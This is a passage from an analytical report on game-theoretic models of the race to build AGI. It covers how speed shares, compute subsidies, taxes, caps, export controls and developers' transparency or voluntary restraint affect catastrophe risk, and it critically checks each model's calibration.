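The result is also modest because a constant speed share puts most of the delay early on. By Gan's formulas, about 11 of the 12 extra months come in the first half of the capability index and only one in the second, where most of the danger lies. The early months still help, because the laboratories learn about safety during them. But the AI Futures Project objects to fixed compute shares because they slow development mostly in the early stages. It would rather slow down late, when the systems are more dangerous and can also help with safety research.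 A rule that adjusted the share over time might therefore achieve more than Gan's common rule with the same total delay.

### More laboratories, with and without more hazard

The figures above for different numbers of laboratories hold the industry's total hazard at a given speed constant.

In Gan's other version, which fixes each laboratory's own hazard at a third of the main scenario's total, the hurdle becomes

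*V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π*,

and the two assumptions give different patterns when the prize is worth three times *B*:

| Laboratories | Hurdle, total hazard fixed | Hurdle, hazard per laboratory fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In the right-hand column, the hurdle falls after three laboratories, so speed shares do not necessarily rise with the number of laboratories, even though total risk does in Gan's cases. The rise from 53 to 75 to 81 percent is therefore weaker evidence about mergers than it appears. A real entrant would probably add some hazard of its own, but the left-hand column excludes this.

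### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Racing raises the risk by 69 percentage points compared with the common rule. Two forces produce this gap: the contest for the prize and the external cost of each laboratory's hazard. Gan removes one at a time to see how much each contributes:

| | Laboratory counts a third of its hazard | Laboratory counts all of its hazard |
|---|---|---|
| With the contest | Hurdle 8.25%, risk 75% | Hurdle 2.75%, risk 33% |
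| Without the contest | Hurdle 0.75%, risk 12% | Hurdle 0.25%, risk 6% |

Removing the contest and having the laboratories count all of their own hazard together lower the risk by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. The contest's share of that reduction depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, a drop of 63 points, or 91 percent of the reduction. If the laboratories first count all of their own hazard, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it by another 27 points, or 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

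The order matters because the forces multiply. A month of delay reduces a laboratory's payoff by 2.75 percent with the contest and by 0.25 percent without it. Counting only a third of the hazard triples either figure. No unique share of the result can therefore be attributed to the contest alone.

The relevant percentage depends on the policy already in place. Ending the contest would produce most of the slowdown if laboratories ignore the harm to their rivals, but would add much less if a liability law already made them pay for all the hazard they create.

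The contest also explains less when AGI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk at full speed, which shrinks the gap between racing and a common rule to 21 points. Removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap and removing it second closes 20 percent, for an average of 44 percent. Gan still assumes that the laboratories choose a speed share of 50 percent. A smaller danger deters them less, so a weaker contest is enough to explain that choice. The hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, of which discounting and the external cost still make up 0.75 percentage points.

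If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, those two would push the laboratories past 50 percent even without competition. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, which would put the model below that threshold. Gan argues that the scenario needs a higher figure because it describes the risk if a full-speed takeoff happens, not the overall chance of a disaster. That is a fair point, but it does not establish how much higher the figure should be.

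### Which results depend on the inputs

The AI Futures Project gave the 75 percent "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe. The 18 months, the three companies and a 40 percent risk under strict regulation come from the same example.

Gan uses the 40 percent to calculate how productive safety research is, treating the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues and compute stops growing. The AI Futures Project was instead describing outside assessors who cap each company's risk, which would also encourage companies to withdraw misaligned models and choose safer designs. If those changes account for part of the improvement, a pause alone would achieve less, and Gan's figure for safety research is too high.

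The assumed productivity of safety research matters a great deal, because slowing down is worthwhile in the model only if laboratories learn about safety in the meantime. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development. If safety research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, the racing laboratories go to the 95 percent ceiling and the risk reaches 89 percent. If it is a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent if speed stayed the same, but the laboratories speed up, so it ends at 66 percent. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard.

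The racing speed is also an input to the model rather than a prediction, because Gan fits *κ* to an assumed speed share of 50 percent. The assumption is plausible. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan collects estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, and that Anthropic spent about 60 percent in 2025. These figures include some safety work, and they describe companies today, before any takeoff period. The racing risk would be 66 percent with an assumed share of 25 percent, and 79 percent with a share of 75 percent. In both cases, removing the contest first would still close at least 90 percent of the gap.

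The model also fixes laboratories' safety effort at 5 percent of compute. If laboratories could change this share, they would move every chip now serving customers into safety, since customers add nothing to their payoffs. The model is therefore a poor guide to how competition affects safety budgets, the question that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study. The 5 percent figure has some support from Anthropic, which used rough labels for a single week to estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety.

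The takeoff period may be too short for the calibration to work. At a speed share of 50 percent, delay saves 10.8 percent a month through extra safety knowledge and adds 2.6 percent through longer exposure, for a net saving of a little over 8 percent. If the same total danger falls within nine months, the exposure effect rises to 6.4 percent while the knowledge effect hardly changes. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes a speed share of 50 percent an equilibrium.

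This is a real possibility, since the median takeoff forecasts that Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months. The forecasters' 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The project has also made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model by accounting for the time needed to train new systems. If *κ* stays at 0.075, the laboratories in Gan's model race at 95 percent in a 9- or 12-month takeoff period and at 33 percent in a 36-month one.

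The model restricts each laboratory to one speed share throughout, so it leaves out the lasting restraint that Fudenberg and Koh find possible when firms respond to each other. Where racing and restraint are both equilibria, no single number describes how much competition speeds up development.

Two of Gan's conclusions hold up better against these doubts than the exact risks and dates, which have much less support. The first is that racing is faster than a common rule wherever a month of delay avoids more hazard at high speed than at low speed. The second is that removing the contest first closes between 69 and 96 percent of the gap across the tests that vary one input at a time. A reader could reasonably use the model to judge which assumptions make competition matter most, but not to tell a government that a common rule would cut the risk by 69 percentage points.

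### Checking a calibration

The same questions apply to any race model with numbers in it:

1. Which inputs did someone measure, which did someone judge, and which did the modeller fit? Gan labels each one, and the central ones are judgments or fitted values.
2. Which results are inputs in disguise? In Gan's model, the contest makes up 94 percent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common rule's. This follows almost entirely from the assumed speed share, the discount rate and the number of laboratories.
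3. Does the modeller refit the model after changing an input? The assumed speed share determines only the product of *κ* and *π*. If the prize's share of industry value, *π*, falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and Gan refits *κ*, nothing changes. If *κ* stays where it was, the speed share drops to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent.
4. Is the solution really an equilibrium? With a nine-month takeoff period, a value of *κ* can satisfy the stopping condition at 50 percent, but that speed gives a laboratory its lowest payoff. It would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can.
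5. Where does the fit fail? Besides short takeoffs and low risks, Gan's fails if the 12-month pause would leave a risk above about 49 percent, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger.
6. What are the units? A saving of 8.25 percent a month refers to cumulative hazard. When the risk is 75 percent, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about 2 percentage points.
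7. Does the model match a fact that the modeller did not use to fit it? For Gan's model, a useful test would be to estimate *κ* separately, for example from how much business past leaders kept after their rivals caught up.

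## Compute and capital limits

Gan's model takes the growth of each laboratory's compute as given. Real developers have to raise money for chips, then wait for other companies to make them, house them and supply the power. A government could make any of these steps easier or harder. It could change how much compute each developer has, the total the industry shares, what compute costs, or what developers may use it for. Proposals to "limit compute" often don't distinguish between these changes, although they have different and sometimes opposite effects on safety in the models.

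### More resources for each developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the conditional risk only when the number of developers is below a critical market size. Above that size, the value of winning is negative and extra resources raise the risk.

The Harris School of Public Policy explains that extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. A limit on compute would delay AGI regardless of the number of firms, but it would make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms and safer in a crowded one. A government therefore has to know which side of the critical size its industry is on before deciding whether to restrict or support developers, and it has no reliable way to find out.

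The worked example from earlier sections does not reproduce this reversal. It has three firms with a third of a unit of resources each. Three is above the example's critical size of 2.2, so by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, extra resources should raise the risk. But doubling each firm's resources lowers the risk from 76.9 to 53.8 percent, because the share spent on speed depends only on the number of firms and the loss from a catastrophe. A firm with twice the resources therefore spends twice as much on safety.

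It also matters whose resources change. The wait below is in the example's arbitrary units of time:

| Change to the three-firm example | Conditional risk | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 3.3 |
| Every firm's resources double | 53.8% | 1.6 |
| One firm's resources double | 63.2% | 2.8 |
| One firm takes a quarter of each rival's resources | 72.4% | 3.7 |
| Every firm's resources halve | 88.5% | 6.5 |
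| A rule limits every firm's speed share to 10% | 70.0% | 10.0 |

Doubling one firm's resources achieves more than half of the reduction in risk that comes from doubling everyone's, because the richer firm has the largest safety budget and wins 52 percent of the time. If that firm takes its extra resources from its rivals, the industry's total stays the same and the benefit is much smaller. Halving everyone's resources delays AGI but makes it more dangerous. The speed limit delays AGI longer and also lowers the risk, because it doesn't reduce the safety budget.

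The example has no discounting, and this turns out to matter. Suppose firms care less about a loss the later it comes. A firm that expects to be worse off even if it wins then has a reason to hold back, because holding back postpones the loss. If its rivals get more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so the firm gains less by holding back and shifts toward speed. With a discount rate of 8 percent per unit of time, raising each firm's resources from 0.296 to 0.305 units raises the conditional risk from 73.8 to 74.0 percent. (Those figures are for the equilibrium in which the firms race. With discounting there is also one in which nobody builds AGI.)

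This reversal is tiny and occurs only in a narrow range. Doubling the firms' resources from a third of a unit still cuts the risk from 73 to 53 percent. But without discounting, no reversal is possible, so this seemingly technical assumption can determine whether extra resources ever make a race more dangerous. Anyone applying Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result to a real policy should first check how the firms in the model discount the future and how quickly safety spending lowers the risk.

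### What happens when compute gets more expensive

Firms in the worked example spend whatever they have, so a higher price would simply be a cut in resources. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers decide how much compute to buy. Each developer divides its purchase between performance, *Xp*, and safety, *Xs*, which produce

*performance = B · Xp^β*

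*safety = A · Xs^α · performance^(−θ)*.

The exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and *θ* sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If its safety level is *s*, it avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), so a level of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. If a disaster happens, every developer takes a loss and nobody gets a prize.

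When two developers are identical, a higher compute price makes the race safer if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and more dangerous if *θ* is smaller. If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety level is multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the safety level starts at 9. If *θ* is 2, the level drops to 6.4 and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90 to 86 percent. If *θ* is 0.5, the level rises to 10.7 and the chance rises to 91 percent. A higher price makes developers buy less compute, which reverses both effects.

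The effects are modest. Suppose either developer can cause a disaster, a disaster would harm each developer as much as winning would benefit it, *A* is 10 and *B* is 1. By the model's equations, raising the price of compute from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of a disaster from 7.4 to 6.4 percent if *θ* is 2, but raises it from 27 to 29 percent if *θ* is 0.5.

There is little evidence on the value of *θ*. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve with size at similar rates, which would suggest safety can keep up and cheap compute does no harm. But that finding is about avoiding offensive or harmful answers. Keeping control of a system more capable than its developers may get harder much faster, in which case *θ* would be high and a tax on compute would help.

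A government or a cloud company could also charge developers different prices. If it subsidizes one developer heavily enough, the probability of a disaster falls toward zero, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to be careful. A small subsidy can raise that probability, because the favoured developer spends part of it on performance while its rivals are still close enough to respond. The result for large subsidies assumes a prize of fixed value. If a better system earns more money even without rivals, as it probably would for a company, the favoured developer still has a reason to hurry.

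Jensen and colleagues next ask which of two developers should get a subsidy that halves the price it pays for inputs. The answer depends on how much harder safety gets as performance rises. When it gets moderately harder, it is best to subsidize the developer that is better at turning compute into performance, because a wider lead takes some pressure off it. When it gets very much harder, no subsidy is best, though subsidizing the stronger developer is still better than subsidizing the weaker one. When performance and safety hardly conflict, keeping the two developers close together can be safer.

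Subsidizing the more cautious developer doesn't always make AGI development safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidize a developer that thinks safety is hard than one that thinks it is trivially easy. But if their opinions differ only somewhat, subsidizing the one that thinks safety is harder often makes development less safe. If the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one. With a comfortable lead, it feels less pressure to cut corners, and its more worried rival is less willing to sacrifice safety to catch up.

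Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameters and keeping the patterns that held in every case they tested, which is not a proof. Developers in the model also cannot leave the race, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of a price high enough to drive some of them out. Its most useful lesson is probably that the effect of a large subsidy is a poor guide to the effect of a small one.

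### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

A regulator that directs how a developer uses its compute can require more safety research without changing the developer's total compute. The developer then has to take the compute for that research from another use. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, and measures both by the services that customers lose.

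Moving a percentage point of compute from customers to safety immediately reduces service to customers. Moving it from capability research instead delays better models and the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a point taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. But the laboratory no longer needs its research compute once the takeoff period ends, so if customers could use that compute at once, they lose a lot by waiting for it.

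The table gives Gan's figures for one percentage point of compute in a laboratory that already devotes 15 percent of its compute to safety, 50 percent to capability research and 35 percent to customers. Services are in the model's index units.

| Where the compute comes from | Services lost | Cumulative hazard removed | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
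| Capability research, if customers can use all the compute it later frees | 0.66 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.37 | 0.041 | 0.111 |

Customers are a cheaper source than capability research if customers could use nearly all of a laboratory's compute after the takeoff period. Capability research is cheaper if customers could use no more than the 45 percent they have at full speed. The two sources cost the same at a customer share of 63.5 percent, which Gan calls the *funding threshold*.

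In Gan's main comparison, the regulator may reduce customers' services during the takeoff period by up to 11.5 percent, or about two months' worth. If customers give up a constant amount of compute, safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Taking more compute early on and less later lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss of services. Safety's share then starts at over a third of all compute and falls to 5 percent halfway through the capability index.

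In this model, early safety research greatly reduces risk while taking little from customers. What a laboratory learns early protects it at every later stage, and customers lose less when compute is still scarce and the models are weaker. At this budget, letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. With a larger budget, customers have so little compute left that taking more would harm them badly, so some should come from capability research too. This happens at a budget of about 30 percent, even if customers could use all the compute that research later frees.

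The answer also depends on how much compute research already uses. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of a laboratory's compute, cutting that share by one percentage point delays research so little that the laboratory loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, however much customers can use. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic may be in this position. Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, compared with at least 62 percent in 2025.

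This is an upper limit on research's share because it includes free users and Anthropic's internal use of its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks the figures down further. Of $8.95 billion in compute spending, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and internal use. That 66 percent includes safety research and staff use of Claude for ordinary office work, so the share for capability research alone could be above or below Gan's 64 percent. The case for taking compute from research is plausible but uncertain at Anthropic, and it is weaker at OpenAI if research took only about half of the company's compute in 2025.

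Two other assumptions could change the answer. Gan assumes that the value of AI services grows with the square root of their quantity, so each extra unit is worth less to customers than the last. Some estimates of demand for these services imply that the value of each extra unit falls faster, which favours taking compute from research. But if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would add more danger through longer exposure than it removed through learning.

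Gan's regulator also controls only one laboratory, and Gan represents its rivals only by limiting any delay to 12 months. In a race, a developer that takes compute from its own capability research falls behind. Taking compute from customers avoids that but reduces revenue. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. Anthropic also says that demand exceeds its available compute, so it could probably earn more by moving compute out of research. It hasn't done so, which suggests that it values research compute more than the extra revenue, presumably in part because it wants to stay ahead of rivals.

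Most past proposals for safety compute have set an amount without specifying where the compute would come from. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A developer could meet either target by serving fewer customers, slowing capability research or labelling more of its existing work as safety. Some safety research also makes models more capable, which would make any such target harder to enforce and less effective.

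### Who holds the compute, and what limits its supply

In 2026, several leading developers rent much of their compute from companies they compete with, whereas race models usually treat a developer's resources as its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and offer rival AI products, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Amazon also owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic, and Google owns 13.7 percent. Close to half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

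These suppliers can already charge each developer a different price, as Jensen and colleagues imagine a government doing. Their motives are mixed. If Anthropic ran short of compute, Google would gain as its competitor but lose as its supplier and part-owner. No supplier has an obvious commercial reason to set the prices that would make the race safest.

Anthropic has been looking for other sources of computing capacity. It has signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion to use Nvidia chips until 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). It also plans to lease capacity in data centres that partners build and run for it, which would make it less dependent on its competitors.

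Money alone can't produce compute quickly. Anthropic told investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections, and that chips and data-centre equipment could run short. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. AI chips also need fast memory and specialized packaging that joins it to the processor. Few companies can supply either at scale, and new factories take years to build.

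Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 shows how much faster capital can grow than compute. The sale and a private placement raised $107.3 billion, according to *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The underwriters then exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which added $12 billion. Excluding what its founders received for their own shares, Anthropic raised about $118 billion before fees, or 13 times what it had spent on compute in the first half of the year. By thezvi's estimate, it had also spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised before the sale.

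The money Anthropic raised in its IPO will buy compute only gradually. The company has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 30, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months before it is needed, so chips ordered with this money may not be running until 2028.

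Over the next year or so, the industry's pool of compute depends mainly on factories and power that already exist or are under construction. A developer that raises more money can outbid the others for a larger share, but if all of them raise more, much of the money goes into higher prices. That is quite likely, because OpenAI is reportedly raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). The buyers in Anthropic's private placement included the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC, which manufactures and packages chips. These suppliers will get some of their investment back as orders.

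In the three-firm example, a developer that takes a quarter of each rival's resources lowers the conditional risk by about 4 percentage points, and doubling everyone's resources lowers it by 23 points. In the short run, raising capital looks more like taking resources from rivals, but over several years it could come closer to increasing everyone's resources. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this longer-run growth would make AGI safer only if the number of developers is below the critical size.

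Long compute contracts also reduce a developer's freedom to slow down. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, and would owe about 80 percent of this whether or not it used the compute. A developer that pauses its research still has to pay for the chips, so it needs another use for them, most obviously serving more customers or doing more safety research.

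### Taxes, caps and export controls

A tax on compute raises its price for every developer. Under Jensen and colleagues' condition, the tax makes the race safer if safety gets harder quickly enough as performance rises. For a developer with a fixed budget, the tax works like a cut in resources, which raises the conditional risk in the worked example.

The government can also spend the revenue. The economist Charles Jones, whom Gan cites, has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. The worked example gives a partial answer. Suppose the tax takes a fifth of each firm's resources and funds public safety research that protects whichever AGI arrives first. The conditional risk falls from 76.9 to 67.7 percent. In response, the firms do less safety work of their own and raise their speed share from 31 to 54 percent, so the expected wait also falls, from 3.3 to 2.3. The tax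 would therefore make AGI safer but speed up the race it was meant to slow. The result would be less favourable if public researchers could not test the firms' most advanced systems.

A cap on how much compute each developer may own delays AGI in both Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and the worked example. The cap never makes AGI safer in the worked example, but it can in their model, depending on the critical size.

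Gan's race model also suggests that laboratories could offset a compute cap by devoting a larger share of their compute to capability research. If a cap halved the compute of three racing laboratories at every date, they would have to double that share from 50 to 100 percent to do as much capability research as before. They would stop at the model's ceiling of 95 percent, which would leave nothing for customers, and the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to only 18.3. A cut of a quarter would not slow the laboratories at all, because they could make up for it by raising the share to 67 percent.

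Real laboratories could not go that far, because they need revenue. The model also assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount, so a cap does not harm safety research in the model. In practice, a cap would probably reduce all three uses. Still, a developer under pressure from rivals is likely to protect its capability research first, so a regulator should not assume that a 50 percent cut in compute means a 50 percent cut in research.

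Export controls raise the price of compute for foreign rivals or cut off their supply. In the worked example with two firms, halving one firm's resources lengthens the expected wait from 4.0 to 6.6 but raises the conditional risk from 62.5 to 66.5 percent. The unrestricted firm becomes slightly more careful, but its weakened rival still wins about a third of the time, and the rival's AGI now has an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe because the rival's safety budget has shrunk. Controls strict enough to take the rival out of the race would avoid this problem. In their work on subsidies, Jensen and colleagues similarly find that a large price difference can make a race safer when a small one makes it more dangerous.

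A longer lead helps mainly if the leaders use it to slow down. Gan's common rule leaves a 47 percent risk of catastrophe when the delay is limited to 12 months. If export controls extended that limit to 24 months, the model's formulas imply that a common rule could lower the risk to about 25 percent. Without such a rule, the three laboratories would keep racing each other at the same speed and waste the extra year.

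A limit on the share of compute that goes to capability research affects speed more directly than a tax or a cap on chips. Developers with long contracts could also sell the freed compute to customers instead of leaving paid-for chips idle. But the limit requires regulators to distinguish capability research from safety research and from ordinary use of the models, and Anthropic says it plans and assesses its compute as a whole, not by individual workload.

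## Voluntary restraint and transparency among developers

Only governments can impose taxes, caps and export controls, but developers could also slow down by choice. In 2026, several of their leaders said they would like to. Whether they do so depends mainly on how soon rivals find out and how they respond.

### One developer commits first

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a developer can sometimes gain by committing to slower, safer development. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, rivals respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too, which can leave every developer better off.

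The two-firm worked example behaves the same way. Each firm has 0.5 units of resources and spends 0.125 units on speed. Suppose one firm commits to spending only 0.10. The other firm now wins more often, so it bears the risk of its own AGI more often, and losing to a safer rival is less bad. For both reasons, its best response is to cut its spending on speed to 0.116. The committed firm's payoff rises from −0.125 to −0.119 and its rival's rises to −0.098, while the conditional risk falls from 62.5 to 60.9 percent.

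The rival gains more than four times as much as the firm that made the commitment, so each would prefer the other to go first. The commitment also has to be visible and hard to break. If the rival did not notice it and stayed at 0.125, the committed firm would get −0.129, less than it started with. If the rival did slow down, the committed firm could then raise its payoff to −0.116 by going back up to 0.122, and a rival that expects this has no reason to slow down.

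A firm benefits only from a modest cut in its spending on speed. In the example, the best level to commit to is about 0.088, and a firm that commits to less than about 0.058 ends up worse off than in the original race. The benefit also shrinks as the number of rivals grows. When one of three firms cuts its spending on speed by a fifth, its payoff improves only from −0.308 to −0.307, and with four firms it gains nothing.

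In Gan's race model, rivals may even speed up when one laboratory slows down. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down. But with three or more laboratories, a head start also adds more to each rival's chances of winning, which encourages it to speed up. For a small slowdown, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business that every surviving laboratory keeps, where *N* is the number of laboratories. This threshold is 3 times with three laboratories and 8 times with four. Gan's main scenario has three laboratories and a prize worth exactly 3 times that business, so a slight slowdown by one leaves the others' speed unchanged.

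They do respond to a large cut, but not by much:

| Speed share of the restrained laboratory | Speed share of its two rivals | Risk with one restrained | Risk if a common rule binds all three | Part of the common rule's risk reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the improvement in the first row comes directly from the restrained laboratory, which no longer adds much hazard. Under the model's formulas, the risk would fall from 75 to about 61 percent even if the rivals ignored the laboratory's restraint. Their response lowers the risk by only another 4 percentage points.

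### Stopping when the rival can see it

In Gan's model, laboratories choose one speed and keep it. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can observe each other. Both advance at the same pace until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again.

At some point in the technology's development, the hazard catches up with the proportional gain in profit, and a firm would no longer gain by going further even if its rival stood still. If one firm stops there, the other sees it at once and has no reason to continue alone. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither goes past this point. This point is the upper limit on how far the technology advances, and the point where a monopolist would stop is the lower limit.

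In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where better technology lowers production costs, the floor and ceiling are close, at 0.51 and 0.59, measured in time spent developing. They are further apart when a firm's market share depends on being ahead. For one set of values in the paper, the formulas give a floor of 1.9 and a ceiling of 3.5. The probability of disaster is 44 percent if development ends at the floor and 78 percent if it ends at the ceiling. Transparency makes the firms stop eventually, but they can still go as far as the ceiling.

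The result also requires the danger to end when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if existing systems stay dangerous. A firm then stops when its proportional gain from continuing falls to

*(growth of the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard)*.

With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard that grows by 0.1 per unit of time, a firm stops once its gain falls to 0.5 if the hazard is 0.1, but continues until the gain falls to 0.1 if the hazard is already 0.9. Firms that already face a high hazard have less of a future to protect, so they take further risks more readily.

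### Late news and distrust

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example of this problem, the hazard rate of disaster is 1 per unit of time while any firm is developing, so a race lasts one unit on average before disaster. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1.

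If both stop now, each firm's future is worth 10 times its current profit. If both race forever, it is worth only 1.18 times. A firm that stops first falls behind, and stays exposed to disaster, until its rival hears the news and stops too. This is better than racing forever if the average lag is shorter than

*(hazard − own gain + loss to rival) / (discount rate × own gain)*,

or 0.75/0.05 = 15 units. With a longer lag, racing forever is an equilibrium.

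With a lag of 15 units in a race that lasts one unit on average, the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of hearing before disaster strikes. That chance is enough because a safe future is worth so much more than a race. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the longest tolerable lag would be 7 units.

When news travels faster than this, the firms always stop eventually. But each would rather stop second and profit from a small lead, so they may wait a while for each other to stop. The faster news travels, the smaller that lead and the shorter the wait.

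Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. *Trust* here is the probability that the rival is the ordinary kind. Restraint can then work in two ways: both firms stop at an agreed moment, or one stops first and the other follows. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the trust that each requires:

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
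|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

When firms learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, each has more reason to stop first, because an ordinary rival will soon follow. But it also becomes harder for them to stop together, because each is tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped.

A partial improvement in transparency can do harm when trust is very low. If trust is 9 percent, two firms with a lag of 2 might stop together or might race, but with a lag of 1.25 they race forever in every equilibrium. With a lag of 0.5, a firm benefits from stopping first, but the model only guarantees that the chance of two ordinary firms racing forever is at most about 75 percent. That limit falls below 1 percent when trust is 50 percent.

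The trust levels required in the table are low because the race is so dangerous. With a hazard of 0.6 and a lag of 2, firms race forever in every equilibrium unless trust exceeds 38 percent. Executives who think the danger is moderate would need considerably more trust in their rivals to hold back.

### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms resume development after a pause. The safety threshold keeps rising, but more slowly than firms can advance at top speed. Firms that advance exactly as fast as the threshold rises make progress without risk, which Fudenberg and Koh call *pacing*.

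Suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. A firm that slows to half speed by itself gives up profit growth of 1.0. If its rival slows down too, it gets back 0.5, so the net sacrifice is 0.5. These two sacrifices are the cut-offs between the possible outcomes:

| Hazard from racing | Equilibria |
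|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

If the threshold rises at a fraction *g* of top speed, the cut-offs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the gain from a firm's own progress and *β* is the loss from its rival's progress. The hazard is an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would reduce the value of racing as much as the changing danger in the model does.

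Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. For two firms level at the safety threshold, pacing (advancing only as fast as the threshold) is worth 0.40 to each, and racing is worth 0.345. If one firm has a small lead of 0.1, racing is still worth 0.345 to it. Slowing to the threshold's pace is worth 0.370 if its rival catches up and then paces too, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. The leader therefore prefers to slow down only if it expects its rival to pace too.

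In one version, developers sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone departs from it. The threat is credible when racing is also an equilibrium. But pacing has to start before the developers get too far ahead of safety. A leader far above the threshold would have to wait a long time, still exposed to danger and earning less than it could, so it prefers to keep racing.

Faster safety progress helps because developers don't have to slow down as much to match it. If the threshold rose at 0.8 of top speed, the cut-offs in the example would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down therefore has a reason to speed up safety research, although firms in this model cannot do so.

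### Hidden capabilities

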